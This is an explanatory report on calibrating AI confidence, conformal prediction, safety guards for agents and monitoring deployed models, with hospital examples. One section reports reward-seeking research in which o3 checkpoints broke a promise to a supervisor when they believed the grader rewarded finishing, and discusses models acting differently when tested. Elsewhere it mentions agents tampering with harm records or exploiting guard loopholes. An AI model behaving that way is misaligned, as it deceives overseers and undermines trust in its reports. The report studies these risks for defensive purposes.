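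The experiments used small Qwen models and took agreement among 20 answers as the confidence. On the medical exam questions in MedMCQA, unanimous answers were correct only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. A policy that treated agreement as calibrated incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss there as the best policy that learned from reviews. The same policy was competitive on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative. The study assumes that reviewers are always right, so it understates how often handing over wastes time.

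### Conformal prediction

A confidence threshold doesn't guarantee any particular error rate if the confidence is miscalibrated. Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee for any model, using graded cases. The system gives a set of answers, rather than a single one, with a chosen probability that the set contains the right answer. For example, a hospital that wants a 90% chance of including the right diagnosis could use 99 graded cases that the model wasn't trained on.

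1. For each case, it looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
2. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. It multiplies 99 + 1 by 0.9 to get 90, and takes the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

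If the model gives four diagnoses 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the 99 old cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Random draws from the same stream of patients satisfy this. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, and the set contains the right diagnosis whenever that rank is 90 or lower. The guarantee holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets.

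*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general guarantee. If no scores are tied, the chance of including the right answer is at least the target and at most 1/(n + 1) above it, where n is the number of graded cases. Here, the chance is between 90% and 91%.

That figure is an average over different possible sets of 99 cases as well as over patients. About 6% of hospitals that followed the procedure would, by chance, get a set of 99 that produces a cut-off that includes the right diagnosis less than 85% of the time in later use. Grading more cases reduces this risk. Stricter targets also require more cases. With fewer than 999, a procedure with a 99.9% target has to include every possible diagnosis.

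If a system acts on sets with one diagnosis and hands over sets with several, it may be right less than 90% of the time when it acts, because the 90% applies to all the sets together. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis, and the set omits the right one for 100 patients. If all 100 are among those 600, the system is right on only 83% of the cases it acts on. A hospital that wants a guarantee about those cases has to test them separately.

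The average can also hide poor results for one group of patients. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of 900 adults and 54% of 100 children, the overall figure is 90%.

### Conformal methods for language models

When a model writes free text, nobody can list all the possible answers in advance. One approach is to sample several answers, score each and keep enough of them to include at least one correct answer with a chosen probability, which is the goal of *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026). But if the model produces no correct answer for 20% of questions, selecting among its samples cannot reach a 90% target. Someone also has to pick the correct answer from the set.

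For longer replies, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024 that doubtful claims be deleted. A program gives each claim in a reply a risk score. For each of 99 graded replies, it finds how high the risk cut-off could go before a false claim got through. It then chooses a cut-off that lets no false claim through in 90 of the 99 replies, and deletes any claim above it from new replies. Under the same exchangeability assumption, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left in a new reply is true.

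A reply with all its claims deleted counts as free of errors, so the guarantee doesn't ensure usefulness. According to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), filtering often leaves replies incomplete or unhelpful. Asking a language model to make the filtered reply read smoothly may introduce new falsehoods, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The number of true claims a filter deletes depends on how well its risk scores rank claims. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) compared six scoring methods in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, using texts about subjects such as films, cities and inventions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a random ranking of Mistral 7B's claims scored 0.19 and the best method scored 0.36. For the newer Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 0.14 and 0.24. With rankings this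 weak, a filter has to delete many true claims to catch most of the false ones.

Rubashevskii and colleagues also found badly served groups in practice. When they set one cut-off for texts about inventions and landmarks together, the overall guarantee held, but the inventions texts were free of errors more often than the target rate and the landmarks texts less often. They then trained a small network to predict a suitable cut-off from the wording of each request, and rescaled the risk scores accordingly. This brought both groups much closer to the target while keeping the overall guarantee. The method needs more graded data, because some of the data is used to train the network. They generated 300 texts in each of eight categories and used 30% of them for this training.

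Filtering claims one at a time can also break an argument. If a dose is calculated from a patient's weight, deleting the weight leaves the dose unsupported. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy that maps which claims depend on which and keeps only parts of the argument that remain coherent. The guarantee then covers the reasoning as well as the separate claims, but it assumes that someone knows the true dependencies, and it may be that no one does.

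All these guarantees no longer hold if new cases stop resembling the graded ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists changes in how people phrase their questions and a change of model among the possible causes. A hospital should therefore recompute its cut-off after every model update.

### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent that books a patient's treatment may take 100 steps, such as reading records, filling in forms and sending messages. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

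The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that misreads the patient's name at the start may get every later step wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer tasks and makes the overall success rate higher than 37%. An agent may also notice a mistake and undo it. Hu and colleagues point out that each decision affects what an agent sees next and its chances of recovering, so a single overconfident decision can derail the task.

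Asking a person to approve all 100 steps would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Most steps are reversible, since the agent can correct a draft or repeat a search. Suppose only five are irreversible, such as sending a prescription or deleting a record, and a check just before each one catches and repairs 90% of the errors made so far, including any in the step the agent is about to take. Each of the 100 steps then has about a one in 1,000 chance of leaving an uncorrected error, so the task succeeds about 90% of the time with five interruptions.

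The confidence threshold should be higher for sending a prescription than for running a search, because a mistaken prescription does more harm. The confidence must cover everything the action relies on, since an agent can be 99.9% sure that it knows how to send a prescription and much less sure that it has the right patient.

Some guards don't use the agent's confidence. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, uses a second model that is given the user's request, the proposed actions and the current screen. It is instructed to block actions that could cause irreversible harm, such as overwriting files, unless the request explicitly confirms that the user intends them. This makes sense because an agent may know how to delete a folder but be wrong about whether the user wants it deleted.

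### Blocking actions on a cautious estimate of harm

A guard can also estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking an action if a deliberately cautious estimate is above a limit. The paper explains the idea with a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world that fits the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A vote might overrule the one member who correctly foresees a disaster, but relying on whoever predicts the most harm ensures that the committee doesn't underestimate the true risk.

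In practice some theories are much more plausible than others, so the method considers only those with enough support from the data. Suppose an agent proposes to raise a patient's dose, and the hospital blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. There are four theories about how quickly the patient's body clears the drug:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm from the higher dose |
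|---|---|---|
| Normally | 60% | 0% |
| Slightly slowly | 30% | 1% |
| Very slowly | 9% | 20% |
| Hardly at all | 1% | 90% |

The probability-weighted average chance of harm is 3%, so a guard using an ordinary calibrated estimate would allow the dose. To get the cautious estimate, the guard ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is 0.05, the guard keeps "very slowly", because its 9% is about a tenth of the 99% total, and drops "hardly at all". The highest risk among the remaining theories is 20%, so the guard blocks the dose.

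Misleading data can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that this probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that starting value, the guard therefore keeps the true theory at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as the guard keeps the true theory, the cautious estimate can't be lower than the true risk. The proof of this guarantee doesn't require the data to be independent.

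The guarantee makes the guard very cautious. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and the hospital wants the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α must be below one in 20,000. The guard would then also keep "hardly at all" and estimate a 90% chance of harm. Such an estimate is miscalibrated because it is meant to be too high most of the time.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea over 10,000 rounds of a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions to earn rewards. If a reward was too large, an explosion ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. With a very small α, the guard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guard that used the ordinary average, sometimes better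 and sometimes worse. The experiment illustrates the trade-off but gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious estimate.

It also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. A game lasted up to 25 steps, and if every step carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%. When the limit was 10%, even a guard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions.

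*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this guard part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own and could check actions proposed by other AI systems. In a later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it. They also limit the total risk over the whole period of use, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk. One way to stay within that limit is to give each release a share of a fixed risk budget.

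### Objections to the proposal

The most basic objection is that the guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted online, argues that checking this condition for a system with open-ended uses would require checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. In the dose example, if the danger is an allergy and no theory mentions allergies, even the most cautious estimate may be far too low.

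Bengio and colleagues state openly that their guarantee requires the true theory to be among those considered. They note that if it is missing and the data are independent, the probabilities can still converge on the theories closest to it. But a theory that predicts ordinary observations well could still be badly wrong about rare harms. This objection seems to rule out a guarantee for a general-purpose agent. It is weaker for a narrow use, such as dosing one drug, where pharmacologists could list the relevant ways patients differ and include a theory for each.

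The 2024 paper lists other difficulties as open problems. Nobody can compute exact probabilities for all the theories that might explain a large body of data, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and its errors could make the guard unsafe. An agent that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimate. Developers would also have to define "harm" in a way that lets a system calculate its probability.

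Harm is also hard to learn from records. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that an outcome was harmful makes the same predictions as the theory that someone recorded it as harmful. If an agent can tamper with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. The cautious method offers some protection, because it would probably keep both theories until the first failure and could block an action if one of them predicts that it would lead to tampering.

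*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another online critique, questions whether a system without goals would avoid the problem at all and predicts that it would have the same kinds of failure as AI agents.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a limit on every guard of this kind. If a language model can produce any text, a program can block all forbidden outputs and allow all permitted ones only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output is forbidden. If no such algorithm exists for a policy, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Many useful policies, such as a maximum dose, are easy to decide, and the theorem doesn't establish how often the limit would matter in practice. But it does mean that no one can promise a perfect guard for every policy. The paper also warns that a guard could create risk through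 what it excludes.

### When abstaining is dangerous

In the game with explosions, a round ended if the guard rejected every action. But an aircraft about to land keeps moving if the software flying it issues no command, and doing nothing may be worse than following a doubtful command.

Under the threshold rule, the confidence required to answer falls as the penalty for abstaining rises. With L at 19, the threshold is 95% if abstaining has no penalty, 20% if it loses 15 points, and zero if it is as bad as an error. At zero, the system should act on its best guess however unsure it is. That may be the least bad choice at that moment, but nobody should approve a design that relies on it.

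The solution is to replace abstention with a default action that is safe without the model. For a landing aircraft, this might be a simpler program that stops the descent and makes the aircraft climb away. If switching to it carries a penalty equivalent to 0.5 points, for instance from fuel and delay, the threshold returns to 92.5%. Engineers therefore have to build a good fallback to make a high threshold possible.

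In their 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option. They acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining carries risk, and that a guard for an agent needs a conservative default action or policy. The guard's decision can depend on which alternative it compares an action with. Suppose a command has a 40% chance of causing a crash, doing nothing has a 50% chance and climbing away has a 0.1% chance. The guard will allow the command if it compares it with doing nothing, but block it if it compares it with climbing away.

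The right default when a system is unsure depends on the situation. Flying straight and level is reasonable at high altitude but fatal in a valley. Withholding a drug is a safe default for a routine painkiller but not for an antibiotic that a patient with sepsis needs within the hour. A system that takes emergency calls might send an ambulance by default, and a patient monitor might sound the alarm. But ambulances are scarce and staff stop responding to constant alarms, so the hospital has to weigh these drawbacks when it chooses a default.

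The default also has to be available in time. If climbing away works only above a certain height, the system must check its confidence before it descends past that height, even if the uncertain decision comes later. The default also mustn't fail for the same reason as the model. A backup that reads the same height sensor will be wrong whenever a faulty reading makes the model wrong. Engineers can test a simple default far more thoroughly than a general-purpose model, but they also have to test the switch between the two, including whether the model's confidence drops early enough to trigger it.

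## How calibrated confidence fails in use

A calibration test covers particular cases, settings and ways of choosing an answer. If any of these changes after the test, answers given with 98% confidence can stop being right 98% of the time, even though they look the same. Other failures can occur even if nothing changes, because calibration does not rule them out.

### Different cases

Suppose a model judges whether pairs of drugs interact dangerously. In the hospital's test, 10% of the pairs were dangerous and the model was calibrated. The hospital then starts using it on a cancer ward, where 25% of pairs are dangerous. Even if dangerous pairs and safe pairs each look the same to the model as before, the odds that a pair is dangerous have tripled, from 1/9 to 1/3. The odds of danger that the model gives in each case should therefore triple too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*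 (2026) recommends a correction of this kind:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(new base odds / old base odds)

Without the correction, the model's warnings at 75% confidence are now right 90% of the time, and its reassurances at 95% confidence are right only 86% of the time. A calibration table that combines warnings and reassurances may hide the problem, because the model has become underconfident in its warnings and overconfident in its reassurances.

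That correction needs only the two base rates, but it doesn't help if the text itself has changed. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) altered four datasets, for example by adding typos, removing punctuation and cutting each text in half. Converting the text to capitals, as an old pharmacy system might, lowered one model's accuracy from 68% to 50%. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, with and without a correction fitted on graded examples.

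| Model | Ordinary text | Capitals | Capitals, with a correction fitted on ordinary text | Capitals, with a correction fitted on capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 26 | 17 | 12 |
| Maya-v1, a fine-tuned model | 6 | 20 | 16 | 9 |

The old correction gave the base model 63% of the improvement a new correction would have given, but gave Maya-v1 only 38%. Maya-v1 had looked far better calibrated on ordinary text, but about half of that advantage disappeared when the text changed.

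Models trained to report their confidence can still be miscalibrated on tasks unlike their training data. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on unfamiliar science and trivia questions, but clear gaps remained. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of a method was well calibrated on data like its training data but did worse than unadjusted token probabilities on other mathematics tasks. These results fit Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence follows accuracy only near the training data.

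A hospital is most likely to act on a model's most confident answers, but these can be among the worst calibrated. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that they were still overconfident on unfamiliar data after temperature scaling. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which larger models tended to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar data, but it also cites an older finding that calibration can deteriorate even when a model keeps some of its accuracy.

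A hospital can detect a shift by grading recent answers and checking whether fewer are right at a given confidence than in the original test. If so, it should fit a new correction to the recent cases. Until it has graded enough of them, it can raise the threshold or send that type of case to a person.

### Different settings

A model's confidence can also change when the model and the questions stay the same. One cause is temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers. Another is quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers with less precision. Both affect the probabilities, so either can break a guarantee based on them.

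In the earlier example of conformal prediction, the hospital used a cut-off of 15%, so it kept the first two of four diagnoses with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. The ranking is the same, but the hospital now keeps only the first diagnosis, so the set no longer contains the right diagnosis when that is the second one.

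Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of setting a cut-off under different settings from those in use. They tested eight small models on hard multiple-choice questions, using the cut-off to decide which answers to include in a set. The settings in use were fixed at low precision and a temperature of 0.5, and the cut-off was set under each of 12 combinations of settings. The target was for 90% of the sets to contain the right answer. When the settings matched, 90.2% did, but this fell to an average of 63.9% when they differed, and to 50.8% in the worst case.

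The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary, so a hospital can't apply one standard adjustment. It should set its cut-off using the exact settings it will run. If it can't control them, it can work out a cut-off for each plausible combination and use the most cautious one. This will usually make the sets larger, but Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that it keeps the guarantee for all of those combinations.

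### Choosing the most confident answer

Many systems generate several candidate answers and return the one with the highest confidence. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose three treatments each have a 70% chance of working, and a model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, independently of the others. The highest estimate is 80% unless all three are 60%, which happens one time in eight. The estimate for the chosen treatment therefore averages 77.5%, although its chance of working is still 70%.

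The model in that example isn't calibrated, since treatments it rates at 80% work 70% of the time. But even confidence that is perfectly calibrated for single answers can become miscalibrated through selection. Suppose a system has candidate answers to 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard, and a second model, the verifier, gives each candidate a confidence. On easy questions every candidate is right, and the verifier gives it 91%. On hard questions every candidate is wrong, but the verifier wrongly gives 91% to one in ten, at random, and 0% to the rest. The system returns the candidate with the highest confidence.

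| Candidates per question | Right answers returned at 91% | Wrong answers returned at 91% | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 10 | 500 | 326 | 61% |
| 32 | 500 | 483 | 51% |

Each extra candidate answer to a hard question is another chance for the verifier to rate a wrong answer highest, and the system then selects that answer.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, found the same pattern in their own models. When their verifier's confidence was between 80% and 90%, 92% of single answers were right, but only 78% of answers chosen as the best of 32 were. With 16 candidates, the verifier's confidence in the chosen answers was too high in 111 of 113 model-verifier pairings.

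A threshold that limits errors on single answers may not limit them when a system selects the best of several. For 67 pairings, Zhuang and colleagues chose a threshold that kept the error rate on single answers below 5%. When they applied it to the best of 16 answers, the error rate was above 5% in 44 pairings. When they instead set the threshold using answers the system had already selected, the error rate stayed below 5% in all 67.

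A hospital should therefore grade the answers that the whole system returns, after any selection. It can also use information from the rejected candidates. In the imaginary example, all ten candidates for an easy question score 91%, but on average only one of the ten for a hard question does, so the average score separates easy questions from hard ones almost perfectly. Zhuang and colleagues used the average score and the number of candidates to correct the system's confidence. After this correction, the gap between confidence and accuracy was at most 2.7 points across 184 settings, including systems that pass uncertain questions to a slower or larger model.

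Selecting among repeated replies can favour inflated confidence even if the answer never changes. Suppose a system acts only on replies with at least 90% confidence, and a model gives the same answer to a question three times, with confidences of 84%, 88% and 92%. The system acts only on the third reply. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that selecting the best of several replies can harm calibration in this way even when the verifier makes no random errors. A pharmacist who rewords a question until the system reports high confidence has the same effect, so the log should also record the earlier attempts.

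### Very small probabilities

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

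In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A flawed argument therefore adds one in a million to the risk, compared with only about one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound. This makes the overall risk roughly a thousand times higher than the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

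A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies suggest that about 1–2% of the drug doses hospital staff give are wrong, even though a mistake could kill someone.

An argument can fail because of its background theory, its model of the particular problem or its arithmetic. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put one risk at less than two in a billion per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000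 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

If an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it probably means the true risk is higher, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues agree that with ordinary probabilities, a flaw can just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Finding a flaw needn't reveal any danger, though. Five years after the Brookhaven collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety analysis had treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed the alternative. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original.

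The weakest part of the calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. The calculation therefore gives a strong reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion figure, but it doesn't establish that one in a million is right.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that reports a one-in-a-billion chance that a treatment will kill a patient. A stated risk far smaller than the system's error rate on similar calculations is a warning sign. If that error rate is 1 in 1,000, the reported figure deserves little weight until someone estimates how likely the patient would be to die if the calculation were wrong.

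Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a low estimate with several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls to about 2 in a billion. But two arguments from the same model may not provide this protection, because both can rest on the same mistaken belief.

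### The same error at a thousand sites

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each ask the same model one question a day. The model gives every answer 98% confidence, and over the long run 98% of its answers are right. If the hospitals ask unrelated questions, about 20 of them get a wrong answer on a typical day, and the number is nearly always between 10 and 30.

Now suppose that each day all 1,000 hospitals ask the same question, perhaps because a regulator has just issued a notice about a drug, and all get the same answer. That answer is wrong on 2% of days, and on those days every hospital receives it. The calibration is still perfect, and the average is still 20 errors a day.

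The difference matters when the harm grows faster than the number of errors. If the country's specialist units can treat 50 poisoned patients at once, they can cope with scattered errors almost every day, but not with 1,000 at once. A short trial may also miss the risk, because there is a 55% chance of seeing no errors in 30 days.

Hospitals could reduce the risk by using different models, but probably by less than they would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models,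 even if they came from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared mistaken beliefs than they appear, because each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that models can also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Picking the same wrong option is better evidence of a shared mistake, though some wrong options may seem right to any reader.

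A second model offers a hospital little protection against errors that both models make, whether those errors come from shared training text or from hard questions. A check that doesn't rely on a language model, such as a table of maximum doses, is more likely to catch them.

An error in a shared model typically shows up as the same wrong answer at several hospitals within a short time. Each hospital sees only one error, so the hospitals or the developer need to collect reports centrally and be able to warn every site quickly. Introducing a new model at 50 of 1,000 hospitals first also limits the damage from errors that only the new model makes.

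### Reports that change under grading

The results of a calibration test apply in use only if the model reports its confidence the same way it did during the test. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report gets the best expected score, so a model that reports honestly and one that reports whatever the grader rewards behave the same way on the test. They may behave differently once the second model's context suggests that nobody is scoring it, or that its users prefer confident answers.

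Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for this kind of motive in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained copies of a model on invented documents about what an automatic grader rewards and what users or the developer want. For example, in one copy's documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and the developer wanted honesty, while in the other's the two were reversed. If both copies tend to do what they believe the grader rewards, the grader influences them more than the developer does.

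The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, none of which had safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. In one task, a model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

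These experiments show that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes a grader rewards. Good calibration in a test is therefore weaker evidence about calibration in use if the model can recognise the test. A model that tries to please graders could still be calibrated everywhere if it assumed that any answer might be graded. The experiments measured coding style and honesty, mostly in short programming tasks, and never tested stated confidence. They also cover a single training run of a model that nobody released in that form. They therefore don't show that any current model states one confidence in tests and another in use, or whether such a difference would make it more or less confident.

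In a small study, *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks with different wording. Prompts that praised caution led to more hedging and fewer confident errors, while prompts that praised competence led to shorter, riskier answers. The wording was explicit, so the study doesn't establish what the model would do if it only suspected a test.

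Research is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. If abstention works like refusal, a test could overstate how often a model will abstain in use.

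A hospital can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by giving it the same cases in two forms, one laid out like an exam and the other like an ordinary request from a ward. If the stated confidence or the abstention rate differs more between these forms than between two ordinary wordings, the test results may not carry over to normal use. A better safeguard is to choose cases for grading after the model has answered them in normal use, so that nothing in the request could have indicated which answers the hospital would pick.

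### A monitoring routine

Grading answers from normal use also helps detect the other failures. To do this, the hospital has to log every answer with its stated confidence and the model version, prompt, settings and tools used to produce it. The log should include abstentions and answers that staff rejected.

The hospital then draws a random sample from each level of confidence, including the highest. Staff already review the cases that the system hands over, but they may never look at an answer given with 99% confidence unless a patient comes to harm. They also can't rely on noticing errors, because a confident error can look just like a confident right answer, as Pandey and colleagues found with Apple's model. Staff complaints are worth recording, but they can't replace a random sample for estimating the error rate.

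The sample should also include some abstentions, to check whether the system is withholding answers it would get right, and extra cases from small groups such as children. Someone who knows the field should grade the answers, or check them against a source that doesn't depend on a language model. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it approved wrong answers that matched its own.

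A running total can reveal a gradual rise in errors. Suppose a hospital pharmacist grades a random sample of 100 answers given at 99% confidence each week. If the system is calibrated, about one will be wrong. Each week the hospital adds the number of errors to the total, subtracts two, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. A total of five triggers an alarm, and the hospital investigates. A calibrated system would cause a false alarm less than once in 30 years on average. If the error rate rose to 3%, the alarm would take about five weeks on average, and if it rose to 2%, about 20 weeks. Setting the alarm at a lower total would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

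Other signals are available before anyone grades an answer. Pan and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the incoming text, the number of abstentions, how often staff override the system, and tool errors. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) applies a similar running total, the Page-Hinkley test, to the entropy of the model's output. When the alarm goes off, the method moves the model's stated confidence towards the model's own rating of whether its answer is true. A hospital would be safer grading more cases instead, because a model that is highly confident in a false answer may also rate that answer as true.

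These early signals can miss a change in the world. If a new trial overturns the standard advice on a drug, the questions and the model's confidence may stay the same even though its answers are now wrong. Only grading the answers against current knowledge will reveal the errors.

Some changes call for a new test without waiting for an alarm:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full test, including important subgroups and the threshold |
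| New prompt, or a new way of asking for confidence | A set of recent graded cases, run again |
| New temperature or numerical precision | Every correction and cut-off based on the model's probabilities |
| New tool or document collection | Cases that depend on it, plus a sample of the rest |
| More candidate answers, or a new rule for passing on hard questions | Accuracy at each confidence level among the answers the system returns |
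| New ward, language or record format | A fresh random sample from that source |

The company that provides a model may change it without the hospital's knowledge. Meyer and colleagues warn that such updates can alter answers and calibration, and they limit their conclusions to the versions they tested. A hospital can detect these changes by running a few hundred fixed cases with known answers every night and looking for sudden shifts in the model's answers or confidence. It should update the known answers when medical advice changes.

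AI agents that store memories or modify themselves can change without a new release. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers treat each change a self-modifying system keeps as a new version and test it again. For an agent that updates itself daily, that could mean testing every day. A hospital that can't keep up with the testing should turn off the updates or save them for a scheduled release, and keep using the version it has tested until the new one passes.

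## How people act on stated confidence

The threshold rule assumes that whoever receives a confidence of 80% treats it as 80%. A program that compares the number with a threshold does this automatically, but a pharmacist may overlook the number, distrust it, or give more weight to a persuasive explanation.

### What readers infer from an answer

Chatbots rarely show a confidence level, so readers have to judge reliability from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers do this. In two experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token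 probabilities but did not show it to participants.

When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, barely better than chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the token probabilities. In the multiple-choice experiments, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

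Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People's estimates had an AUROC of 0.54 (0.5 is chance) with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Readers responded sensibly to "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to fit the model's token probabilities, to simulate a system that chooses its phrases that way. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has some way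 to find a better one, and across those experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Overall accuracy and the record on similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of telling people how reliable an AI is in *Beyond Predictions*. The 272 participants, who received a bonus for doing well, judged from short profiles whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. It had low confidence in four of its eight errors and misleadingly high confidence in the other four.

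The last two columns compare the odds of following a wrong suggestion with the odds for people who saw only the suggestion.

| What participants saw | Right decisions | Odds of following a confident error | Odds of following an unconfident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| AI's suggestion only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Suggestion and its confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
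| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

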